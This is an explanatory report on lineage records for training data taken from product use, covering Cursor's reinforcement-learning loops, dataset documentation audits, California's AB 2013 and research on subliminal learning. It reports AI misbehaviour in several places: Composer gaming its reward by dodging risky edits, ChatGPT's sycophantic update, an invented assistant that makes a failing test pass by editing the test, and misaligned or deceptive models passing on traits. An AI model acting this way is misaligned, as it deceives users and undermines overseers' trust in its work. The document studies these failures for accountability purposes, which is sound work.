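# Lineage records and audit trails for training data drawn from product use

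## How product use becomes training data, and what a lineage record is

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts using examples. Many of those examples come from books, web pages and public code, but others come from people using products built on the model. When people chat with an assistant, let a software agent edit their files or press a thumbs-down button, the company behind the product can record the interaction and train the next version of the model on it. A usage-derived example is one training item made this way, whether a whole conversation, an agent's session or a single reaction. A lineage record is the stored history of one usage-derived example: its source, the changes the company made to it, the rules that permitted its use in training, and the training runs that used it.

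Such records are needed when something gets into training that shouldn't have. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trained a model called Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A footnote to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase was accidentally included in the training data. The snapshot gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's in-house test, though Cursor says the exact impact is unclear. A few months earlier, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) had described the same test as "completely avoiding train-set contamination". A single conversation among millions is much harder to find again than a company's own codebase, which is large and familiar to its engineers.

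### Imitation and reward

Companies train models on product use in two main ways. The simpler is supervised fine-tuning, in which a company selects transcripts it considers good and trains the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). At every position in the transcript, training raises the probability of the token that came next. Researchers do the same with agents. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, lists among its predecessors a project in which strong models worked through coding tasks and smaller models learned to imitate the recorded sessions.

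The procedure does not distinguish good transcripts from bad ones, so any judgement of quality has to be made when the transcripts are selected. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2 model, similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model trained only to predict the next token can write code but can't tell correct code from incorrect code. Usage data can also enter training through next-token prediction at a very large scale. Cursor says the training of Grok 4.5 included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" covering how developers and agents work on codebases, but doesn't state at which stage it was used or how it was chosen.

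The second way is reinforcement learning. The model produces output, something scores it with a number called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents cheaply, notes that in reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model under training also generates the sessions it learns from. In a deployed product, the score can come from what the user did next.

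Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, is the clearest published case. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or ignores. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

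0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will stay silent when it estimates the chance to be lower. (The reward in actual use is more complicated. It also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.)

To turn rewards into new weights, Cursor uses the policy gradient, a standard formula for the direction in which the weights should move:

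∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the suggestion, π is the probability that a model with weights θ produces that suggestion, R is the reward, and E is an average over many cases. If R is 1 for every selected transcript, the formula reduces to the supervised fine-tuning update, computed on text that may have come from anyone. When rewards vary, the same text can push the weights in opposite directions. A reward of +0.75 makes an accepted suggestion more likely, while a reward of −0.25 makes a rejected one less likely. A record that keeps an example's text but not its reward therefore doesn't show whether training made that text more or less likely.

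The average in the formula is taken over suggestions from the current model, and data that meet this condition are called on-policy. Once training changes the weights, the stored suggestions belong to the previous model. Jain explains that the only way to get new ones is to deploy the new model and observe how users respond, which is why Cursor built its systems for speed. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (the saved weights at one point in training, hence one identifiable model version) and collect the data for the next step. About 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

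### Cursor's loop for Composer

Composer is an agent that responds to a request by reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applies the Tab method to it. One cycle runs as follows.

1. Code inside the editor on the user's machine (client-side instrumentation) records what the user does with Composer's work and translates it into a signal.
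2. Data pipelines on Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and distil them into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of those rewards, and applies the change.
4. Cursor runs the updated model through its evaluation suites, CursorBench among them, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and users' reactions to it supply the next cycle.

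The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship an improved Composer several times a day. This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Most interactions are short enough that a user's feedback arrives within an hour of the suggested edit.

The public account is thin at step 2. Cassano speaks of finding signals that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, and in the same interview he declined to describe the reward for Composer's main reinforcement learning run. Jackson and colleagues reveal that part of the live reward derives from the edits the model makes. The outcomes they chose to report give a further hint. In an A/B test, which shows different versions to different users and compares the results, the real-time method changed Composer 1.5 like this:

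| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes, margins of error, or whether the percentages are relative changes. The figures are also averages over the whole product, so nobody could trace a 2.28% improvement back to the sessions that produced it.

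For now, this loop only refines a Composer model that has already been trained by other means, though it updates every weight and repeats several times a day. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and gave it further training on code and then a large run of reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, Cursor's infrastructure partner, explains that simulation has a statistical advantage because the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times and the attempts can be compared, whereas a real user's request gets a single attempt. Cassano adds that a model must already be good before users will give it any feedback.

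### What people can still review

A company that makes a checkpoint every five hours produces up to 33 model versions in a week. One billion tokens, which is less than Cursor collects in a cycle, is around 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50,000 hours to read them, so 10,000 people would have to read without a break to finish before the next checkpoint. People can therefore review only a sample of the examples. They can also write the rules that score and filter the examples, set the tests that a new checkpoint must pass, and watch the totals. Dzhulgakov describes the work similarly, saying that experts write the evaluation rules and look at where the product fails rather than judge individual attempts in reinforcement learning.

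Watching the totals catches some faults. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. But a trend like this becomes visible only after some checkpoints have gone out. If a drift starts on Monday and an engineer spots it on Thursday, about fourteen versions will have gone out in between, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Investigators then have to reconstruct what went into those versions, using only what the company stored at the time.

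A slower release schedule, with months between models, gives people more time to try each one, but it doesn't by itself let a company identify which training signal caused a problem. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has experts spend significant time with each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks", and also tests candidates on a small number of users. It described the vibe checks in its account of a faulty update, in a passage highlighted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. Despite these checks, OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and it made ChatGPT sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The update included several changes, among them an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but in combination they may have caused the sycophancy.

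### Lineage, provenance and audit trail

The terms "lineage" and "provenance" recur in proposals for better records, and people often use them interchangeably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) defines lineage as the record of a data element's sources, transformations and destinations. Provenance includes lineage but also covers origin, ownership and custody, meaning who created the data, under what authority and with what rights attached.

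For a coding session, lineage would record that a script removed a password from the transcript before training. Provenance would include who owned the code on the screen and whether the user had agreed to its use. At Cursor, agreement depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on, but may store and train on codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets when it is off. An example's provenance therefore includes whether Privacy Mode was on during the session, which nobody can recover from the text.

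An audit trail is a time-ordered log of events and decisions, kept so that someone else can reconstruct what happened. It covers the whole pipeline, whereas a lineage record covers one example's path through it. An audit trail would record, for instance, that an engineer loosened a filter on Tuesday afternoon and that a colleague approved the change, which affects every later example.

Anyone who holds the lineage record of a usage-derived example should be able to answer three questions from it.

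- **Which source?** The session and the moment it came from, the permission that covered it, and the checkpoint that was serving the user.
- **Which admission rule?** An admission rule is any filter, classifier, sampling rule or reward threshold that decides whether a candidate enters training, and with what weight. In reinforcement learning, the answer has to include the reward itself.
- **Which model version?** The checkpoint that came out of the training step that used the example. In a loop like Composer's each checkpoint starts from the last, so every later version inherits the effect in some diluted form.

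### An invented coding assistant

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A coding assistant runs on a five-hour cycle like Composer's. In each cycle, it collects 1,000,000 candidate examples averaging 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens in total. Its admission rules let 200,000 of those examples into training.

On a Tuesday at 09:12, a user asks the assistant to fix a failing test in a program that reads dates. The assistant, running checkpoint 411, opens two files and proposes an eleven-line edit that makes the test pass by changing the test, leaving the fault in the program. The user clicks "reject" and repairs the program by hand. The editor sends the company's servers an event containing the session number, the edit number, the time and the word "rejected". A pipeline joins the event to the conversation, a filter searches the text for passwords and finds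 none, and a reward rule assigns −0.25, the figure from Jain's illustration. Sampling then selects the example as one of the 200,000. By mid-afternoon, checkpoint 412 is live and very slightly less likely to edit tests when the program is at fault.

| Question | Answer for the rejected edit (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which source? | Second edit in the session, Tuesday 09:12, produced by checkpoint 411; the user's setting allowed training |
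| Which admission rule? | Password filter: passed. Reward rule: −0.25. Sampling rule: kept |
| Which model version? | Checkpoint 412 and its successors |

This user clicked a button, but a "rejected" label can rest on much weaker evidence. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method for autocomplete. Its software logs a suggestion as not accepted if the user fails to press Tab within 10 seconds or makes some other edit. The entry would be the same whether a programmer disliked the suggestion or was interrupted by a phone call. The user's own repair is also useful, because the company could use it as a transcript for the model to imitate. One session would then produce two training examples, one that the model learns to avoid and one that it learns to copy.

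The 800,000 candidates that were left out also need some record, because excluding them affected the weights. Cursor found such an effect when it discarded examples with broken tool calls and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

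## Dataset documentation and how accurate it has been

Most documentation of training data describes whole datasets. A single document states where a dataset came from, what it contains and who may use it, and these answers are supposed to hold for every item in it. Researchers and companies have produced such documents for years, and auditors have checked some of them for accuracy.

### Datasheets and their machine-readable successors

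The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and published the final version in 2021.

A datasheet for a dataset consists of written answers to questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under composition, the creators state how many items there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and whether any are confidential. Under collection process, they describe how and when they obtained the data, and whether the people concerned consented and can later withdraw consent. Under maintenance, they say who looks after the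 dataset and how often they will update it.

A dataset's creators fill in its datasheet. Gebru and colleagues want them to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. The researchers oppose automating the process because its main purpose is to make creators think. They tried the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were in a group of their own, so the researchers spread them among the other groups. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual questions that don't require creators to make a legal judgement.

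Outsiders have trouble answering the same questions. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) describes a version for experts who didn't create the dataset, and notes that these experts will rarely know much about how the data was collected or cleaned. A datasheet therefore depends on what its creators know and are willing to write down. Gebru and colleagues write that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains, and that they didn't intend it for tracking provenance or versions.

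People have to read datasheets one at a time, which is impractical for a developer who trains on hundreds of datasets. Several later formats put similar information into fields that software can read. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) introduced one of these, Croissant, which extends Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), search engines can find a dataset described in Croissant wherever its owner publishes it, and common machine-learning software can load it directly.

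A Croissant file has four parts: general facts such as the dataset's name, licence and creators; a list of its files; the fields in each record, with their data types; and machine learning details, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates these files. The tool includes responsible-AI information only when a user supplies it, because software can detect a file's format but can't determine whether anyone agreed to its collection.

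The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, has published Data Provenance Standards with a similar purpose. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components), also have fields for datasets, so a training set can be listed beside code libraries. All these formats make documentation easier to search and combine. Software can check that a licence field is filled in, but not, from the field alone, that the licence is correct.

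### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

Lawyers and machine-learning researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative checked by hand the licence labels of 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. The audit was published as *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and then in a journal as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024). The auditors compared their findings with the labels on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and datasets, and on Papers with Code, which indexes research papers with their code and data.

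For each dataset, an annotator gathered every statement about licensing from the three sites, the academic paper and the collection itself. The annotator looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code, and recorded "unspecified" if there was none. The team sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required attribution, or required adaptations to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, the team used the strictest terms. Volunteers also went through about 500 academic papers to find where the text originally came from, because its sources are often lost after several rounds of repackaging.

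| Compared with the auditors' findings | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site lists no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Site's category matches the auditors' | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site's category is too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

After the manual search, the auditors still could not find a licence for about 30% of the datasets. In most cases where a label was missing, therefore, the authors had stated a licence somewhere but the site had not recorded it.

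The "too permissive" row counts both wrong labels and missing ones, because it includes datasets that have a restrictive licence but no licence listed on the site. The audit's counts for Hugging Face separate the two. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 of the 1,858 datasets, and fewer than half of these labels (260) fell in the same category as the auditors' finding. For 164 datasets, Hugging Face listed a licence allowing commercial use, but the auditors found no licence for the data. For another 122, it listed commercial use, but the auditors found a restriction to non-commercial or academic purposes. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook the licence on the code in a GitHub repository for a licence on the data.

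The auditors' answers are also uncertain. They relied on what dataset authors reported, and they counted OpenAI's terms of use, which prohibit using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. That legal choice is disputed, and the terms may not bind someone who obtained the output from a third party. OpenAI's terms made up 12.3% of the licences in the audit, so a different choice could noticeably change the error rates, though the rate of missing labels would still be around 70%.

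The Initiative later extended the work in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), which covers more than 3,700 text datasets from 108 collections and also audits speech and video.

These audits still treat a dataset as one unit. The 2023 audit included ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. All 77,000 conversations share a single entry, which can't show who took part in a particular conversation or whether that person agreed to its use in training. The auditors could consult public papers, repositories and licence files, but conversations inside a company's product usually have no such public records, so a missing fact may be impossible to recover later.

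### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the presence of personal information or copyrighted material, the period of collection, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers may give ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law has no penalties of its own and would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law.

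The National Law Review points out that the law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so usage-derived data is covered. Developers must also post a disclosure before releasing a substantial update, meaning one that materially changes a system's functionality or performance. It is unclear how this applies to a training loop like Cursor's for Composer. A single five-hour checkpoint may change too little to count, but several hundred of them over a few months could add up to a substantial update without any single release requiring a disclosure.

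The published summaries are very general. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's summary lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Popular AI adds that OpenAI groups the data across its systems and says that collection began around 2018. Other companies' published descriptions, reproduced in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, are no more specific about user data. Mistral says that it trained a model on user input and output from products such as its chatbot, Le Chat. Google says that it uses data from users of its products and their interactions with the model, in accordance with its terms and privacy policy. Neither statement specifies how many conversations the company used, how it chose them, or whether users' reactions served as rewards.

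The EU's AI Act also requires a summary of training content. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (March 2026) reported that only four providers had published one, all with small or open-source models.

xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, is challenging the California law in court. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets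 could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general to show that its own were.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, though one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The same court doesn't approve every duty to disclose. On 9 November, in a ruling described in Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but found that a duty to report emissions from their wider supply chains likely violates the First Amendment. By 28 November the court had published no decision in xAI's appeal. AB 2013 remains in force,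 and the constitutional questions are still open.

### Composition without reasons

Orr argued in October 2026 that more detailed summaries of what datasets contain still wouldn't make companies accountable, because readers would learn little about why the data was included or how anyone could contest it. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers choose which pages to collect. Orr also says that datasets result from improvised, repeated decisions, which documentation later presents as a tidy sequence, so readers can't see that someone could have decided differently.

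AB 2013 requires developers to explain why they cleaned or processed their data, but only in a high-level summary, so a phrase like "to improve quality" is probably enough. The datasheet goes further because dataset creators are supposed to consider its questions before and during collection, when the choices are still open, though this helps only if they do so at the time.

Orr's objection applies especially to product feedback. A summary listing "user data" among the sources could have stayed the same when OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training.

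The best argument for these disclosures is that they give people a place to start. Popular AI notes that an illustrator who wonders whether Grok trained on her drawings may get the name of a source and a collection period to check. California's legislature also wanted consumers to be able to compare systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that the companies building AI systems control nearly all the information about them, and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* proposes a minimum standard that would show which sources went into which dataset. It says this isn't enough for full accountability but is necessary for other kinds of regulation to work.

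These are good reasons to require summaries. A person who learns that a company trains on conversations can look for a setting that stops it or use another product, though it is less clear that many people will. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares training-data disclosures with nutrition labels and concludes that current policies often fall short of their aims, partly because the requirements are hard to enforce. A summary also can't help someone who already knows that a product's conversations enter training and needs to find out what happened to one of them.

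### Which answers change with each batch

A datasheet describes a finished dataset, but a feedback loop produces a new dataset every few hours. Documenting each five-hour cycle of the invented coding assistant from the previous section would take 1,752 datasheets a year. Gebru and colleagues recommend an updated datasheet for each new version of a dataset that changes infrequently, but they acknowledge that streaming data will probably need different questions, such as how many items arrive per second.

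Most of the work of rewriting the datasheet for each batch (the examples that enter training in one cycle) would be unnecessary, because many answers stay the same between cycles. The datasheet's questions can be sorted by how often their answers change.

| Answer needed | Questions adapted from the datasheet |
|---|---|
| Once per pipeline, and after any change to it | Why does the company collect this data, and who is responsible for it? What software collects and cleans it? How can users give or withdraw consent? |
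| Once per batch | How many examples are there? What period do they cover? How large was the pool they came from? Are there known errors or gaps? |
| Once per example | What is its label or reward? Did this user consent? Does it contain anything confidential? What did cleaning change? Which other examples are related to it? Which training run used it? |

Some of the original questions need answers at more than one level. For consent, the pipeline's datasheet can quote the privacy setting, but only an example's record can show that the setting allowed training at a particular time. For sampling, the datasheet can describe the method, the batch record can give the numbers, and the example's record can show whether that example was selected.

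Batch records show changes that a general description would miss. If one of the invented assistant's filters breaks on Wednesday and 350,000 examples get through instead of the usual 200,000, the count for that batch will show the jump immediately, while a datasheet written in January will still describe the filter as it was meant to work.

Every figure in a batch record can be correct while the training data is badly wrong. Suppose a bug assigns each reward to the next example in the batch, with the last reward going to the first example. The number of examples, the numbers of positive and negative rewards, and the average reward all stay the same. But Tuesday's rejected edit may now have a reward of +0.75 instead of −0.25, which would make the assistant more likely to tamper with tests. Someone could detect the error only by comparing individual examples with the events that produced their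 rewards.

The same problem arises with consent. If 400 sessions in a batch came from users who had refused to let their data be used for training, a batch record might include that number, but the company couldn't remove those sessions without knowing which they were.

Croissant could describe the layout of example-level records, with fields for the session, the reward and the checkpoint. The company would still have to store a row of values for each example. At 200,000 examples per cycle, that is about 350 million rows a year, not counting rejected candidates. Each row can be fairly short, because it can refer to a numbered version of the pipeline's datasheet instead of repeating it.

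Such references are safe only for facts that are the same for every example. On the dataset-hosting sites, contributors applied a code licence to the data that came with the code. A company would make a similar mistake if it wrote in its datasheet that users had consented and its software copied "consented" into every row. Each row's consent entry has to come from the user's setting at the time of the session.

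## Recording where each example came from

An origin record is the part of a lineage record that shows which source an example came from. The company has to write most of it during the session, before anyone knows whether the example will enter training, because some of the information can change or disappear. The user may later change a privacy setting, a new checkpoint may replace the one that generated the response, and a web page the agent read may be taken down.

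### The fields

This is a full origin record for the invented assistant's rejected edit, with a few more invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session | s-7f3a91, second edit |
| Time | Tuesday 09:12 (edit shown); 09:14 (user clicked "reject") |
| Product and region | Code editor, Germany |
| Permission setting | Training allowed, copied at 09:12 and again at 09:14 |
| Terms in force | Version 14 |
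| Model that wrote the edit | Checkpoint 411, built on base model B |
| Tools called | Read file (twice), edit file, run tests |
| Outside content | None |
| Redactions | Password filter, version 6: nothing removed |

The session identifier is pseudonymous, which means it is a code that doesn't reveal the user's identity by itself. A separate table, open to few employees, links the code to an account. The code should be random, because if the company made it by hashing the user's email address (turning it into a short fingerprint), anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match. If a user withdraws permission, the company can use the table to find that user's examples, although removing their effect from a trained model is much harder.

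The record stores a copy of the user's permission setting because a link to the account would show only the current setting. If a user refuses training on Tuesday and agrees to it on Friday, anyone who follows the link on Saturday will wrongly conclude that Tuesday's session was available for training. The record also includes the version of the terms because companies revise their terms, and "allowed" may cover different uses before and after a revision. It includes the product and region because terms and laws differ between products and countries.

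Examples from agents need a longer record. If the assistant had fetched an answer from a programming forum, the record would need the page's address, the time of retrieval and a hash of the text, because the page may change. For agents that pass work to other agents, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "decision–action lineage" with one entry for every handoff, so that an investigator can see which agent introduced a piece of text.

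The redaction entry should give the filter's version and the type and position of anything the filter removed. It should not include the removed text, because that could put a password in the record. If engineers later discover that version 6 missed a common type of password, they can search for every example that only version 6 checked.

### Examples made from other examples

Companies often train on something made from a transcript instead of the transcript itself, such as a summary, a model's rewrite, or a preference pair, which is two responses to the same request with a label showing which is better. In the invented session, the assistant's edit and the user's own repair would make a natural pair. A derived example may not share any sentences with its source, so it needs pointers to its parents, the items it came from.

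The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such histories in 2013. It is called PROV, and it has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a transcript. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities, such as redaction. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. (An AI agent can be an agent in this sense, but so can a company or a simple script.) The history of the preference pair, traced backwards, looks like this:

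1. The preference pair is an entity. A pairing activity generated it on Tuesday afternoon, using the cleaned transcript and the user's repair. The responsible agent was a script.
2. The cleaned transcript is also an entity. A redaction activity generated it from the raw transcript, with version 6 of the password filter as the agent.
3. The raw transcript and the repair both came from the activity with the code s-7f3a91, the coding session. Its agents were the user and checkpoint 411.

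These pointers lead from the pair to the session's origin record. This pair came from one session, but a summary of complaints about date handling might come from forty, each with a different user. A cautious company would give the summary the strictest permission attached to any of those sessions. If one of the forty users had refused training, the company would have to discard the summary or rewrite it from the other thirty-nine sessions. Without the pointers, it wouldn't know that the summary included that user's session.

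A reward model, which learns from preference pairs to predict which responses people will prefer, can keep scoring new responses after the company has deleted those pairs. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) therefore want an audit trail to cover how a company gathered human feedback, the preference datasets and reward models it made from that feedback, and the training runs that used them. They observe that organisations now tend to scatter this kind of information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

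### Why the generating model matters

If each record names the model that wrote the response, engineers who discover that checkpoint 430 is faulty can find everything it wrote and keep it out of later training. Without this field, they would have to read the responses and remove the bad ones, which research on subliminal learning suggests won't always work.

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that isn't made up solely of numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls, and ask it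 to name its favourite animal.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Preferences also passed through computer code. When the teacher was misaligned and tended to give harmful answers, its student did too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes the researchers' conclusion that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour.

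The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Later experiments have looked at how much the two models need to share. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose initial weights and training data are known. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did.

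| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The points are percentage points of probability that the student names the animal. The first three rows are for Pythia models, and the last is for transfer between Pythia and another family, OLMo. The effect can occur without a shared base, but it is far weaker. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a skill, counting letters. A student improved by 16.8 percentage points when it trained on text from a more capable teacher with the same base, a Qwen model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's text, compared with 9.3% for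 its control. This student was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

These results are why the origin record includes the base model as well as the checkpoint. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so a Composer transcript could be a riskier source for another company's Kimi-based model than for a model with a different base. The product name alone wouldn't show that the two models share a base.

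Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the original weights instead of the weights themselves. They found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and that it depended on the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its responses when it had the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as in training. With an empty prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% baseline.

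Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. With the smallest possible LoRA addition, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More data strengthened the transfer, however, and they concluded that full training needs orders of magnitude more data than a small addition does. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full training in a Pythia model. Cursor's loop for Composer updates every weight, which should weaken the effect, but it also collects billions of tokens per cycle, which might restore it.

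None of these experiments used transcripts from a real product, where users write much of the text. Most of the traits they tested are also trivial. In a loop where each checkpoint learns mainly from its own responses, subliminal learning may add little, because the model already has whatever traits its responses carry. The danger is greater after a rollback. Suppose the invented company finds that checkpoint 430 is deceptive and returns to checkpoint 411, but keeps 430's best-rated transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. The two checkpoints share a base, so the transcripts might bring back some of the deceptiveness even if they all look harmless.

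Better filters may not solve this, because the signal need not be in any single example. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the overall frequency of each number. These sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A reviewer could not find such a signal by looking at one sequence. If each record named the model that produced it, engineers could exclude 430's transcripts without detecting the signal.

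### Tracing interaction data at Meta

Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes a working lineage system for AI products and follows data from the company's AI glasses through it. As an interaction enters Meta's web servers, software probes record where it goes. When the servers save it, the system reads configuration files and database queries to work out which tables receive it. When the app calls a language model, the system logs the checkpoint, the input and the response. Finally, it connects the tables to training jobs and to the checkpoints those jobs produce. A training job that uses protected data can start only if every data asset it needs is permitted for that purpose.

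A shared software library connects these steps by attaching the same key to the reading of one asset and the writing of the next. An earlier engineering post, Meta (2025), describes another method: comparing a sample of the data going into a process with the data coming out. If a Facebook Dating user enters "Atheist" as a religion and the same word appears in a log, the system reports a data flow with high confidence. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, the system finds no match, and a person has to decide whether the two are related.

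Software that creates a summary or a reward should record a pointer to the source data at the same time. Comparing data afterward is a poor way to find the sources of derived training examples, because a value such as a reward of −0.25 does not resemble the session it came from.

Before tracing anything, Meta had to catalogue millions of data assets, which took several years. Jha and Aydin, in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, describe lineage graphs at Meta with billions of connections.

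Even so, Meta's two posts mostly describe lineage for tables, columns, jobs and models. The system could show that a checkpoint was trained on a table of a million sessions, and it could block that table. But like a batch record, it couldn't by itself identify the one session whose user had refused consent. Neither post reports how many data flows the system misses, so outsiders can't judge how complete its lineage records are.

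### Where origin records fail

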